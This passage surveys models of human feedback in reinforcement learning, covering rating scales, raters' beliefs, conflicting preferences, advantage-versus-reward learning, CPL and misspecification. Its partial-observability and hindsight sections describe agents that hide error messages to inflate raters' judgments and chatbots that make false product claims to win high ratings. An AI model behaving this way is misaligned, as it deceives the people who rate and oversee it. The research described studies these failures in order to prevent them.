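*Multi-trainer Interactive Reinforcement Learning System* (2022) uses two labels on the grounds that they are easier to give and that errors in them are easier to correct. In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) compared labels from one group of online workers with numerical ratings from another on the same robot task. When people judged the same behaviour again, they were less consistent with numbers than with labels. Even so, Yu and colleagues found that numerical ratings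 improved learning when the algorithm handled them properly.

These findings are compatible. Someone who rates the same behavior 7 and later 8 has been inconsistent on a ten-point scale, but would have pressed "good" both times. The change from 7 to 8 may be noise, while the gap between 2 and 8 is informative. A feedback model for ratings should therefore allow for small errors in the number, rather than treat it as exact or keep only whether it was good or bad.

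A rater can also indicate how much better one option is. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) had people compare two robot movements by setting a slider between them. The learning model treated the slider position as dependent on the difference in reward, with normally distributed errors. Robots learned significantly better from the slider than from plain choices, both in simulation and with people, although people found plain choices slightly easier. The slider still gives raters a second movement as a reference point, and it captures some of the information a plain choice loses about how much better one movement is.

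### When the rater sees only part of what happened

Reliable raters can still give misleading feedback if they don't know what the agent did. In an experiment by Amodei and others in 2017, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from their angle it looked like a grasp.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, adapt the logistic rule to such cases. The rater sees an observation o, forms a belief about what might have happened, and scores o by the average return under that belief:

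score(o) = the sum, over everything that might have happened, of P(it happened | o) × its return

A standard algorithm treats the rater's feedback as a score for what actually happened, so it learns to reward the agent for behaviour that looks good to the rater.

One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 if the user sees the error and −6 if the agent hides it, since the user then has to find the fault. Not trying is worth 0. A rater who sees a log that doesn't mention the software thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the agent never tried. The log scores 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6, so at β = 1 the rater prefers it to a log with a visible error about 99% of the time, and the agent learns to hide errors. If the rater put the chance of a hidden failure at 90%, the log would score −5.4,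 and hiding the error would no longer help.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which the agent makes the rater overestimate its behaviour more than an optimal policy would, and appears to earn a higher return. A rater who is too suspicious causes the opposite problem, which they call overjustification. If the rater assumes that a silent log means the agent did nothing, the agent may print a long log that the user doesn't want, giving up real value to avoid being underrated. They prove that, when the same events always look the same to the rater, a policy that looks best without being best must show at least one of these faults relative to a truly optimal policy that doesn't look best.

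An algorithm that knows the rater's beliefs can correct for them. In four simulated versions of the installation tasks, the standard algorithm never found the best behaviour, while the corrected one found it in three. But Lang and colleagues attribute one of these three successes to luck, because the rater's choices did not determine which behaviour was best.

This ambiguity can remain even with unlimited feedback and a perfect model of the rater. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so the rater's choices reveal only an average of the two outcomes' values. The agent could infer a very high value for succeeding with errors hidden and a very low one for succeeding openly, and still fit all the feedback. Without such ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned returns.

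Nobody can list a rater's beliefs about every possible sequence of events in a complicated task. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that people think in features, such as "the hand has grasped the ball". The rater's score for an observation is

score(o) = the sum, over features, of how strongly the rater believes the feature is present × how much they value it

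If a rater gives a robot hand a score of 10 because they believe it has grasped the ball, the algorithm should learn that grasping the ball is worth 10, not that holding a hand in front of the ball is worth 10.

Lang and Forré show that the assumed features need not match the rater's exactly. The model only needs to be flexible enough to represent every combination of values and feedback that the rater's true beliefs allow, provided the feedback then leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but have not tested this. So far, the experimental support for modelling raters' beliefs comes from simulated raters whose beliefs the researchers knew.

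### Judging before the consequences are known

A rater can see everything an agent does and still misjudge it if the consequences come later. Models such as bootstrapped return allow for errors in the rater's forecast of those consequences, but the agent may also influence the forecast. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this with shopping chatbots in *RLHS*. A customer who believes a chatbot's false claim that a television has 8K resolution may rate the conversation highly and regret the purchase later.

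They address this by showing the rater a simulated outcome before asking for a judgment. The simulator predicts what happens after the customer's decision without using the chatbot's claims about the product. The chatbot therefore cannot improve its rating by raising the customer's hopes, even if the simulator is inaccurate.

Liang and colleagues trained one chatbot on judgments made straight after the conversation and another on judgments made with partial knowledge of the outcome. They then gave 200 people product requirements and had each person shop with one of the two chatbots. Utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

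| Average result | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on hindsight judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers kept the product | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots received almost identical immediate ratings, although one served people much worse. For that chatbot, immediate satisfaction did not correlate significantly with utility (p = 0.47). This is good evidence that an immediate rating can be a poor measure of value when the agent controls what the rater knows. It is weaker evidence about training on people's hindsight, because a language model supplied all the judgments used in training.

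Hindsight also brings back the problem of luck, since a rater who knows the result may mark down a sensible gamble that lost.

### What trainers believe about the learner

Advantage feedback also requires the rater to have a belief about how the agent usually behaves. Lang and colleagues show that a rater who knew the agent's policy and the environment exactly, and reasoned perfectly, could give correct feedback without watching anything, by calculating the policy's expected return. They call this case unrealistic.

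A rater's mistaken beliefs about the learner can turn praise into blame. Suppose a dog takes the short path a quarter of the time and the flowerbed otherwise, which gives the long way an advantage of 4 − 8 × 0.25 = 2. An owner who believes the dog already takes the short path three-quarters of the time will calculate an advantage of −2 and scold it for taking the long way. COACH can tolerate this error, but a learner that treats each signal as a judgment of the action will conclude that the long way is wrong.

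Trainers have to infer the policy from what they see, and Solomon and colleagues showed that trainers can miss a decline when they see the learner only in familiar situations. A learner can help by revealing what it has learned. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019), people taught a virtual learner to sort objects, with and without displays of what the learner expected the teacher to do. The paper reports that the displays helped, but everyone taught without them first, so practice may explain part of any improvement.

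*Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (2021) had 20 students act as teachers and showed them a map of the learner's current reward estimates and its most likely actions. The learner assumed that its teacher chose examples to suit what the learner currently knew. When a random teacher replaced the students, this learner lost its advantage over one without the assumption, and its results varied much more. A learner that assumes its teacher tracks its progress can infer too much from the feedback of someone who doesn't.

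In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) built a learner that estimates what its teacher believes the learner knows, an ability psychologists call second-order theory of mind. The learner looks for signs of two biases in the teacher: concentrating on examples that resemble the rule while neglecting those that would rule out alternatives, and expecting the learner's replies to fit what the teacher already believes. When the teacher's choices suggest a mistaken belief, the learner states its guess about what the teacher is trying to convey and names the alternative that remains possible.

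The analysis covered 30 people who taught a card-sorting rule by placing cards in two bins. Each person taught three learners, one that modelled the teacher's beliefs and two that did not. After the learners gave two-part replies, people chose significantly more informative cards for the learner that modelled their beliefs than for either of the others. They also rated its replies as more useful, with an average of 3.62 compared with 3.14 for each of the others. But they were no more confident that they understood what it knew, and the learners did not differ significantly in how long teaching took or how many unnecessary cards people placed.

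The study suggests that a learner can improve teaching by responding to what its teacher seems to believe. But the teachers gave examples rather than praise or blame, so the study doesn't show that trainers would give more accurate advantages. Researchers could test this directly by asking trainers to predict the learner's next actions and checking whether their feedback follows those predictions.

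### When raters want different things

The assumptions so far concern one person with one goal, but most datasets combine answers from many people, and the algorithm usually doesn't know who gave which answer. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the answers but is missing from the algorithm's input, such as the rater's identity, their income or the criterion they had in mind.

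Suppose 60% of raters find option X better than option Y by 1, and 40% find it worse by 10. If everyone votes for the option they prefer, X wins 60% of the comparisons. The logistic rule explains this with a lead of log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.4, for X. But the average difference in value is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−10) = −3.4

The algorithm treats a firm disagreement between two groups as mild uncertainty within one person. It would learn the same lead for X if the minority preferred Y by only 0.1, and X would then be better on average.

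The result also depends on the assumption about errors. If each rater followed the logistic rule with β = 1, the majority would pick X only 73% of the time, because their preference is weak, and the minority would almost never pick it. X would then lose, with 44% of the comparisons. It wins only if β is above about 1.6. Noise makes the result depend partly on how strongly people feel, but not enough to recover the average of −3.4.

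Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when an algorithm sees all pairs of options equally often, the logistic rule ranks the options by their average share of wins against the others, which voting theorists call the Borda count. Suppose there is a third option, Z, and the majority rank the options X, Y, Z while the minority rank them Y, Z, X.

| Option | Share of comparisons won | Average |
|---|---|---|
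| X | 60% against Y, 60% against Z | 60% |
| Y | 40% against X, 100% against Z | 70% |
| Z | 40% against X, 0% against Y | 20% |

Adding Z puts Y first, although nobody has changed their mind about X and Y and nobody likes Z best. The majority could return X to first place by falsely claiming to prefer Z to Y, which would cut Y's average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters may have such an incentive to misreport their preferences.

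The logistic rule does rank options by average value if the hidden context adds the same kind of independent, well-behaved variation to every option. Without such an assumption, no algorithm can always recover the ranking from comparisons, even with unlimited data. Numerical ratings could recover it, because fitting them by least squares estimates each option's average value. In the example, honest ratings on a common scale would show that X is worse by 3.4. This is a strong argument for ratings, but it holds only if people use the scale in the same way, and someone who wants more influence can exaggerate their ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues also caution that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

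Their own method, distributional preference learning, gives each option a range of possible scores instead of one. In one version, each option has a mean μ and a spread σ, and

P(a over b) = Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread suggests that something missing from the data affects people's judgments.

They tested this on an existing dataset in which raters had compared some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The text of the answers explained 89% of the variation for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined. The method detected the conflict without data on which criterion each rater used.

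After detecting a conflict, a system still needs a rule for acting on it. The researchers scored each answer by the low end of its range, which penalises answers that one group might strongly dislike. They tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers from a language model. A standard model of the combined data scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of cases. For another version of their method, which gives a probability to each of several possible scores, the figure was 13% using the low end and 32% using the average. The improvement therefore came from using the low end, not from learning the ranges alone.

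### Preferences that run in circles

A single score also fails if most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because A would have to score higher than itself. *REBEL* (2024) points to two sources of such cycles: pooling groups that want different things, and judging different pairs by different features. For example, someone might choose between two robots by speed and between two others by safety.

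Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the score with a preference model that takes two answers and predicts how often people prefer one to the other. Training then looks for a policy π that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

π* = the policy that maximises, over π, the minimum over π′ of P(π over π′)

This policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies. No other policy can beat it more than half the time, though it may have to choose its answers at random.

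In their example, three equal groups each have one firm preference and are otherwise indifferent. The first group prefers answer B to A, the second prefers A to C, and the third prefers C to B. Each preference wins two-thirds of the pooled votes, so the pooled preferences form a cycle. The equilibrium gives each answer a third of the time. If the first group shrinks to 31.3% and the others grow to 34.3% each, a policy that maximises a single score always gives answer A. The equilibrium changes only slightly, to 34.3% for A, 34.3% for B and 31.3% for C.

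Other researchers, including Swamy and colleagues (2024), have developed the approach. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces an algorithm that, during training, keeps the policy close to a slowly changing average of its past versions, and reports competitive results with language models. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the equilibrium to image-generating models, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

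Dropping the score removes the need to force circular preferences into a ranking, but it doesn't give the algorithm information about how much people care. With X, Y and Z, the equilibrium without a penalty is always to choose X, because X beats each of the others 60% of the time. The logistic rule chooses Y, which is better than X by 3.4 on average. Munos and colleagues' argument for fairness to different groups is therefore convincing when preferences are circular, but an equilibrium can still ignore a minority that has much more to lose. Researchers have also debated for decades how often one person's preferences are circular, and the answer remains unclear.

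Asking raters for the missing context can make some disagreements easier to model. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), people name criteria such as speed or carefulness and compare two attempts on each. The algorithm uses the logistic rule to learn a separate score for each criterion and trains the robot to act on all of them. Across six tasks, including folding shorts and setting a table, this approach beat methods that used overall preferences or simple success labels by 38 percentage points.

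Scoring carefulness and speed separately still doesn't settle how much carefulness to give up for speed. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, note that people may legitimately rank values differently, and that combining their views can hide whose priorities took precedence. The robot's users can change the trade-off after training by asking for a higher score on one criterion, so the designer doesn't have to choose one for everyone.

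## How does the assumed model change the algorithm, and what does a wrong one cost?

A designer who fits comparisons with the logistic choice rule does the same calculation whether people compare segments by partial return or by regret. Knox and colleagues (2023) point out that in both cases the algorithm learns a function g(s, a), sums it over each segment and uses the totals as the two scores.

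g is the reward if people compare partial returns, and the optimal advantage A* if they compare by regret. The designer has to decide which one g is, because the next step depends on it.

A reward covers only one step, so the agent still has to plan or learn by trial and error which actions lead to the most reward overall. An optimal advantage already accounts for future reward, so the agent can act greedily, taking the action with the highest g in each state. At the junction by the flowerbed, if g is a reward, it is −1 for all three routes, and the dog has to find out what lies beyond each turn. If g is an advantage, its values are −8, −4 and 0, and the dog can take the short path immediately.

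The usual procedure assumes that people choose by partial return. If they instead choose by regret, as the delivery game suggests they often do, the designer learns an advantage and then plans with it as if it were a reward.

### Why an exact advantage makes a harmless reward

This mistake does no harm if the algorithm has learned A* exactly. A* never rises above zero, so no course of action can earn a positive total, and an agent that always takes a best action earns exactly zero. Every state therefore has a value of zero, and the planner's action values are

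Q(s, a) = A*(s, a) + γ × 0 = A*(s, a)

The planner ranks the actions as A* does, so the best policies are the same as under the true reward. The discount factor doesn't affect this ranking, so setting it wrongly for the planning step does no harm.

Learning can even be faster with A* as the reward. A dog that cuts through the flowerbed then loses 8 at once, whereas under the true reward it finds out only later that the rest of the walk brings 3 instead of 11. Knox and colleagues ran Q-learning on 100 grid tasks and found that it learned more efficiently from A* than from the true reward, whether A* was exact or estimated from 100,000 error-free comparisons. But this learning is unnecessary, since the agent could have acted greedily on A* from the start.

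### When errors push the agent towards or away from the end

The algorithm has only an estimate of A*, whose highest value in a state may not be zero. Comparisons between segments of equal length cannot correct an error that is the same for every step, just as they cannot detect a constant added to every reward under the partial return model.

Suppose a dog loses 1 for every step until it reaches the house. A step towards the house has an A* of 0. A step away has an A* of −2, because the dog must also walk back. If all the estimates are 1.5 too high, they become 1.5 and −0.5. A dog that greedily picks the action with the higher estimate still goes home. But if a planner treats the estimates as rewards, one step towards the house and one step away earn a total of 1, so it keeps the dog walking back and forth forever.

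Errors in the other direction make an agent end a task when it should continue. Suppose a guard dog should patrol a yard indefinitely, and leaving the yard ends the task with a penalty of 10. Each step of the patrol has an A* of 0. If the estimates are 0.5 too low, each step counts as a loss of 0.5. A planner that discounts the future little or not at all will then leave the yard, because the penalty is smaller than the total loss from patrolling.

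Knox and colleagues predicted the effect of such errors from the loop with the highest total reward. If that total is positive, the planner avoids ending the task, and if it is negative, the planner seeks to end it. This bias hurts performance only when the planner should do the opposite.

They tested the prediction in 1,080 runs covering 90 small grids, three dataset sizes (10, 100 or 1,000 comparisons), segments of one or two steps, and simulated raters who did or did not make mistakes. The best policy was to continue forever in a third of the grids and to finish in the rest. In 1,005 runs, planning with the estimated advantage worked exactly as well as acting greedily on it. The two differed in the other 75 runs, in the predicted direction in 73 of them. In the remaining two, both agents were near-optimal.

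This helps explain why algorithms that assume partial return have worked so well even though that assumption fits people's choices poorly. It is weaker evidence about larger tasks, since none of these grids had more than ten cells. The raters were also simulated, and followed the regret model. Nobody has explained what makes the best loop's total positive or negative, so a designer can't tell in advance which bias to expect.

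One remedy is to subtract the highest estimate in each state from all the estimates there, which restores the maximum of zero. In the 90 grids, planning then gave the same results as acting greedily. But a designer confident enough in the regret model to do this could act greedily instead. If people had compared partial returns, the subtraction could change the best policy, because it would erase the difference between a state where every action earns a high reward and one where none does.

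Knox and colleagues prefer to remedy the added constant by letting segments continue with zero reward after the task has ended. In 30 random grids, these extra steps moved the highest estimate in each state closer to zero, though not all the way. Planning worked poorly without the steps, but with them it worked about as well as acting greedily.

The opposite mistake can be more serious. If people compare partial returns and the designer has the agent act greedily on the result, the agent looks only one step ahead. In the delivery game, it would drive to an adjacent coin even if that took it away from the destination. Planning with the extra steps can work under either model, so it is safer when the designer doesn't know how people are judging, though the agent may still wrongly seek or avoid the end of its task.

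### Fitting a policy directly to comparisons

Acting greedily is easy when choosing among three routes but harder with a robot arm, which can move in infinitely many ways. There may also be no reward function whose optimal advantages match the learned numbers. A designer could instead use the regret model to learn a reward function, but the algorithm would then have to re-estimate the best behaviour every time its reward estimate changed.

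Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoid these problems by fitting the policy itself to the comparisons. Their method, CPL for short, starts from a common variant of reinforcement learning that pays the agent a bonus for behaving unpredictably. The agent maximises the expected sum of

γᵗ × [rₜ − α log π(sₜ, aₜ)]

The coefficient α sets the size of the bonus. Unlikely actions have very negative log-probabilities and so earn large bonuses, which keeps the agent from putting all its probability on one action. The best policy under this objective has a known form:

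π*(s, a) = e^(A*(s, a) / α)

Taking logarithms gives

A*(s, a) = α log π*(s, a)

The advantage of an action is therefore its log-probability under the best policy, multiplied by α.

With α = 2, the best policy at the junction takes the flowerbed 1.6% of the time, the long way 11.7% and the short path 86.7%. Multiplying the logarithms of these probabilities by 2 gives advantages of about −8.3, −4.3 and −0.3. They are all 0.3 lower than before because the bonus raises the value of the state, but the gaps between successive advantages are still 4.

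CPL puts this expression into the regret model, so a segment's score becomes

α × the sum of γᵗ log π(sₜ, aₜ)

A neural network supplies the probabilities, and training adjusts it to make the observed choices as likely as possible. This makes the actions in preferred segments more probable relative to those in rejected ones. The policy in the example predicts that a rater will choose the short path over the long way 98% of the time. If raters chose it only 73% of the time, training would bring the policy's probabilities for the two routes closer together, until the short path was about 1.65 times as likely as the long way.

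The algorithm never learns a reward function and never plans. It also avoids the problem of the added constant, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, which rules out raising every log-probability by the same amount. This constraint also ensures that the learned policy is optimal for some reward function, however little data the algorithm has. Hejna and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons from raters who follow the regret model, the algorithm learns the policy the raters want.

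With limited data, many policies can fit the comparisons equally well. Suppose a rater prefers action *a* to action *b*, and action *c* never appears in the data. A policy that takes *a* 60% of the time and *b* 6% fits this preference exactly as well as one that takes *a* 1% of the time and *b* 0.1%, because both take *a* ten times as often as *b*. But the second policy takes *c* almost 99% of the time.

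CPL deals with this by multiplying the rejected segment's score by a number λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5 and α = 1, the rater's choice has a probability of 71% under the first policy and 24% under the second. Training therefore favours policies that stay close to the recorded behaviour.

### How well it worked

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer. For each task, they recorded 2,500 attempts by policies that succeeded about half the time and cut the recordings into 64-step segments. A program then chose between segments using an expert policy's estimate of regret.

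The main competing method assumed that choices follow partial return, learned a reward function on that basis, and then ran reinforcement learning on the fixed recordings. Since the program chose by regret, the method used an advantage as if it were a reward, this time on tasks much larger than a ten-cell grid.

When the agents received measurements of their surroundings and the program made only one comparison per segment, CPL did better than earlier methods in five of the six tasks. It did better still when the program compared every possible pair. When the agents received only camera images, CPL did better on four tasks and tied on one with the full set of comparisons, but the two methods were about equal on most tasks with the smaller set. Training CPL from images took 10.2 hours instead of 16.5, and its networks had 2.1 million parameters instead of 9.6 million. In these tests, using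 the advantage as a reward always took more computing time but only sometimes reduced performance.

A test with human choices gave less clear results. It used comparisons that Kim and colleagues had collected for simulated walking and hopping robots. Each dataset had only 100 or 500 comparisons, so the researchers first trained a separate model to predict the person's choices and used it to label many more pairs.

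| Robot and recordings | Partial return | Kim and colleagues' importance weights | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, including expert behaviour | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walking, from an agent's training history | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopping, including expert behaviour | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopping, from an agent's training history | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL had one clear win and one clear loss. Hejna and colleagues suspect it lost because one person made the choices in that case by following rules planned in advance, which may not have resembled regret. Their explanation is plausible, but if it is right, those choices are also poor evidence of how people normally judge.

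Other researchers built on CPL in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) to learn safe behaviour from fixed recordings. They chose it because partial return has been criticised as a model of people and because the reinforcement learning step is computationally difficult.

### Who made the recording?

CPL scores each recorded action as if a perfect agent would take over right after it. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* argues that this assumption causes errors in learning when the recordings come from imperfect agents.

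Suppose some recordings show the dog that digs on the short path, and others show a dog that walks straight home. A rater who considers each dog's habits prefers the long way for the first dog and the short path for the second. If the data doesn't identify the dogs, the algorithm gets one preference against the short path and one for it. It may treat the difference as chance, as if something sometimes blocked the path, and rate the two routes about equally.

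The proposed solution is to attach to each segment the policy π that produced it. The algorithm then scores each action by the negative regret Q^π − V*, which the researchers show is equal to

α × [log π*(s, a) − K(s, a)]

The first term is the same as in CPL. K measures how far the recorded policy is likely to depart from the best one at later steps, giving distant steps less weight. It sums the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, over the states the recorded policy would visit. K is zero for an agent that behaves perfectly from then on. It is large for the digging dog, so the algorithm can attribute the short path's defeat to the digging instead of the decision to take the path.

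This requires even more of the rater than ordinary regret does. The rater has to know the best possible behaviour and also predict what the recorded agent would have done next. The algorithm needs less information because it estimates K from the later steps in the segment.

The researchers used the same six robot tasks. The recordings came either from policies of similar skill or from a mixture of policies that succeeded 20% and 50% of the time. The table shows the average success rate over the six tasks.

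| Recordings and comparisons | Imitating preferred segments | Partial return | CPL | Policy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar skill, every pair compared | 58.4% | 62.7% | 50.9% | 68.2% |
| Similar skill, one comparison per segment | 55.4% | 68.7% | 51.1% | 71.7% |
| Mixed skill, every pair compared | 42.7% | 52.3% | 34.1% | 57.5% |
| Mixed skill, one comparison per segment | 44.0% | 57.8% | 40.4% | 66.2% |

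Policy labels gave the best average in all four settings, but they beat the partial return method in only 14 of the 24 combinations of task and setting. Some of their largest gains came from a single task, picking objects from a bin.

CPL's results are harder to reconcile with those its inventors reported. It did worse than the partial return method in 23 of the 24 combinations, and worse on average than imitating the preferred segments. The researchers prepared the simulated choices differently from CPL's inventors and acknowledge that theirs may have been noisier. If noise explains the discrepancy, CPL may be sensitive to it, which would be a serious drawback with human raters.

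Labels are easy to supply when the designer's own agent made the recordings. When nobody knows the policy, the algorithm can assume that the policy would always have taken the recorded actions. This assumption lowered performance slightly when the policies had similar skill, but substantially when their skill was mixed. The experiments don't show whether people take an agent's likely next steps into account, because a program made all the choices. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* adapts the method to language models and argues that regret is a useful objective even when actions have fully predictable results.

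### Replacing the perfect standard with a forecast

In SP3O, the rater's forecast of how the agent would continue takes the place of the best behaviour. Assmus and colleagues use the resulting comparisons to update the policy directly:

1. Record several runs of the current policy and cut them into segments of L steps.
2. Show random pairs of segments to raters, with several raters for each pair.
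3. Convert the share of votes p for the first segment into its lead, log(p / (1 − p)).
4. Make the actions in the leading segment more likely, in proportion to the lead, but limit how far the policy can move before the next round.

If 44 of 50 raters choose the first segment, p is 0.88 and the lead is about 2. As in COACH, the feedback determines the direction of the update directly, without a reward function. Assmus and colleagues prove that segments from the current policy give the same policy gradient as complete runs, apart from a scale factor. The rater's forecast makes up for the part of the run that the segment leaves out.

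The best segment length depends on how good the forecasts are. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in estimating a policy's value from segments is at most

(1 / (1 − γ)) × √(L log(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) × ν

Here N is the total number of steps the raters watch, and ν is the largest error in their forecasts. The forecast error counts in full with one-step segments, and 61% of it counts with 50-step segments and γ = 0.99. But with the longer segments, the raters see a fiftieth as many in the same viewing time, which makes the first term seven times as large. For a simulated running robot, the best segment length increased with viewing time, as the formula predicts.

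SP3O was compared with three methods that judge complete runs, using three simulated robots. In the longest runs, SP3O beat all three methods on every robot with at least one of the segment lengths tried (5, 20 or 50 steps). Choosing the best length afterwards favours SP3O somewhat. The comparison also left out CPL and policy labels, so it doesn't show which method that learns from segments works best.

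In a second test, SP3O was used to train a language model with 6 billion parameters to produce less toxic text, with sentences as segments. SP3O did better than one competitor and about as well as another. When the language model wrote longer texts, SP3O reduced toxicity in fewer training steps, while both competitors slowed down. But an automatic classifier judged each sentence only by its own toxicity, so this test involved no forecasts and does not support that part of the feedback model.

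SP3O needs new comparisons throughout training, with several votes on each pair (a program supplied 50 in the robot tests). Collecting these votes from people would be expensive. CPL can learn from one fixed set of choices.

### How wrong can a model be?

No rater follows any of these models exactly, so researchers have asked how far a model can be from the truth before an algorithm infers badly wrong goals. Their results mainly concern inverse reinforcement learning, in which a learner infers a reward function from a person's actions. The same question arises for praise and comparisons, but the theorems don't automatically apply to them.

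Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result is that a person could behave almost exactly as the assumed model predicts in every state and still have goals very different from the ones the algorithm infers. This is possible for any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, even if those actions are the ones the person was most likely to take.

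The proof alters the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. For example, if a driver turned the wheel by 12.37 degrees, a tiny spike in probability at that angle hardly changes how the driver steers, but it can change which goal best explains the recording. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice.

The encouraging result rules out these spikes. It assumes that the probability of an action changes smoothly with the person's goals and doesn't reverse direction. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should not make them choose vanilla. Under this condition,

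average squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2 / c) × average error in the model of behaviour

The constant c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the person's goals. Halving the error in the model halves the limit on the error in the reward, so better models of people are worth having even if they remain imperfect. In tests on grid tasks and a spacecraft-landing game, with simulated biases and human demonstrations, small errors in the model also did not cause large errors in the reward. But the condition fails in a simple navigation task that Hong and colleagues describe.

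Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic, concluding that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. They also object to how Hong and colleagues measure the error. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 changes the numbers enormously but leaves the best behaviour the same. Rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 are almost equal, yet one encourages an action and the other discourages it. They instead use a distance that is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. They also drop the assumption, which rarely holds, that only one reward function fits the data best.

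An earlier analysis, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), examined the exact conditions under which each model of behaviour tolerates misspecification. It treated two reward functions as either equivalent or not, so it could not distinguish small errors from large ones.

Both sides agree that a model can match a person's behaviour very closely and still lead to the wrong goals. They differ mainly in emphasis. Hong and colleagues' experiments suggest that ordinary biases do much less harm than the worst case, while Skalse and Abate want guarantees that cover every case. The guarantees matter more for an agent that could do serious harm.

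Skalse and Abate also study models of the right form with a wrong parameter, such as the discount factor. In Shah and colleagues' example, going left gives a reward of 4 and then 10, while going right gives 10 at once, so someone with γ = 0.5 goes right. Suppose an algorithm is given the immediate rewards but assumes γ = 0.9. It can fit this choice only by estimating the later reward at less than about 6.7. This estimate still correctly predicts that the person goes right, so a good fit to the original choices would not reveal the error. But if the algorithm later has to choose between the later reward and one worth 8, both now available at once, it will choose the 8, although the person would rather have the 10.

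A learner can also be wrong about which options the person had, the subject of *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021). If an owner takes the long way because the short path is flooded, a learner that assumes the short path was open will infer that she prefers the long way. According to Skalse and Abate, mistakes about the available options can be catastrophic.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines another possible mistake, which is to misjudge whether the person is teaching. A literal person acts on their own preferences, whereas a pedagogic one chooses actions that will inform the learner. Suppose a robot doesn't know whether its owner likes only tea or likes tea and coffee equally, and it sees her make tea. If she is literal, this favours "only tea" by 2 to 1, since someone who liked both would make tea half the time. If she is teaching, she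 must like only tea, because she would have made coffee to show that she liked both. If the robot assumes she is teaching when she is literal and likes both, it will be certain of the wrong answer half the time. If it assumes she is literal when she is teaching, it will only be less certain than it could have been.

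## What do these models imply for training language models?

Mistaking an advantage for a reward does harm when an agent plans over many steps. The usual way to train a language model on human comparisons avoids this harm because it optimizes only the next reply. A rater reads a prompt x and two replies, y₁ and y₂, and picks the better one. The algorithm uses the logistic choice rule to fit a score to many such choices, and further training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The state is the prompt and any earlier conversation, the action is the whole reply, and each segment is one step long.

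### Why reward and advantage look the same

Suppose the conversation ends after the reply, so that the reply's action value Q* is just its reward r. If raters choose by regret, the lead of the first reply is

A*(x, y₁) − A*(x, y₂) = [r(x, y₁) − V*(x)] − [r(x, y₂) − V*(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

The state value V*(x) cancels because both replies answer the same prompt. If the replies have rewards of 3 and 5, their advantages are −2 and 0. The difference is 2 in both cases, so both models predict that raters will pick the second reply 88% of the time. Such choices can't show which model the raters follow, no matter how many are collected.

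*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states the general rule that two reward functions predict the same choices and have the same best policy if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt.

Many current algorithms also subtract their own baseline. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (Li, Fu and Guo, 2026) describes the common procedure, in which the model writes several replies to one prompt and a reward model fitted to comparisons scores them all. Each reply's advantage is its score minus the group's average. That average estimates V^π, so the algorithm can estimate the advantage under the current policy without the rater needing to know how the model usually replies.

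### A reward with no future

Most conversations continue after the first reply, so dialogue is a task of many steps, in which rewards are supposed to add up. Knox and colleagues looked at how ChatGPT, Llama 2 and other models were trained for dialogue, and found that the models chose each reply for its score alone. If the score is a reward, this amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0, which Knox and colleagues call "an unexplained decision".

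If the score is an optimal advantage, the same procedure needs no assumption about γ, because A* already includes the future. The code is identical under both readings, so the success of these chatbots isn't evidence for either. But the readings lead to different algorithms if a designer wants a reward function for a whole conversation, for example so that the model can learn from long-term outcomes.

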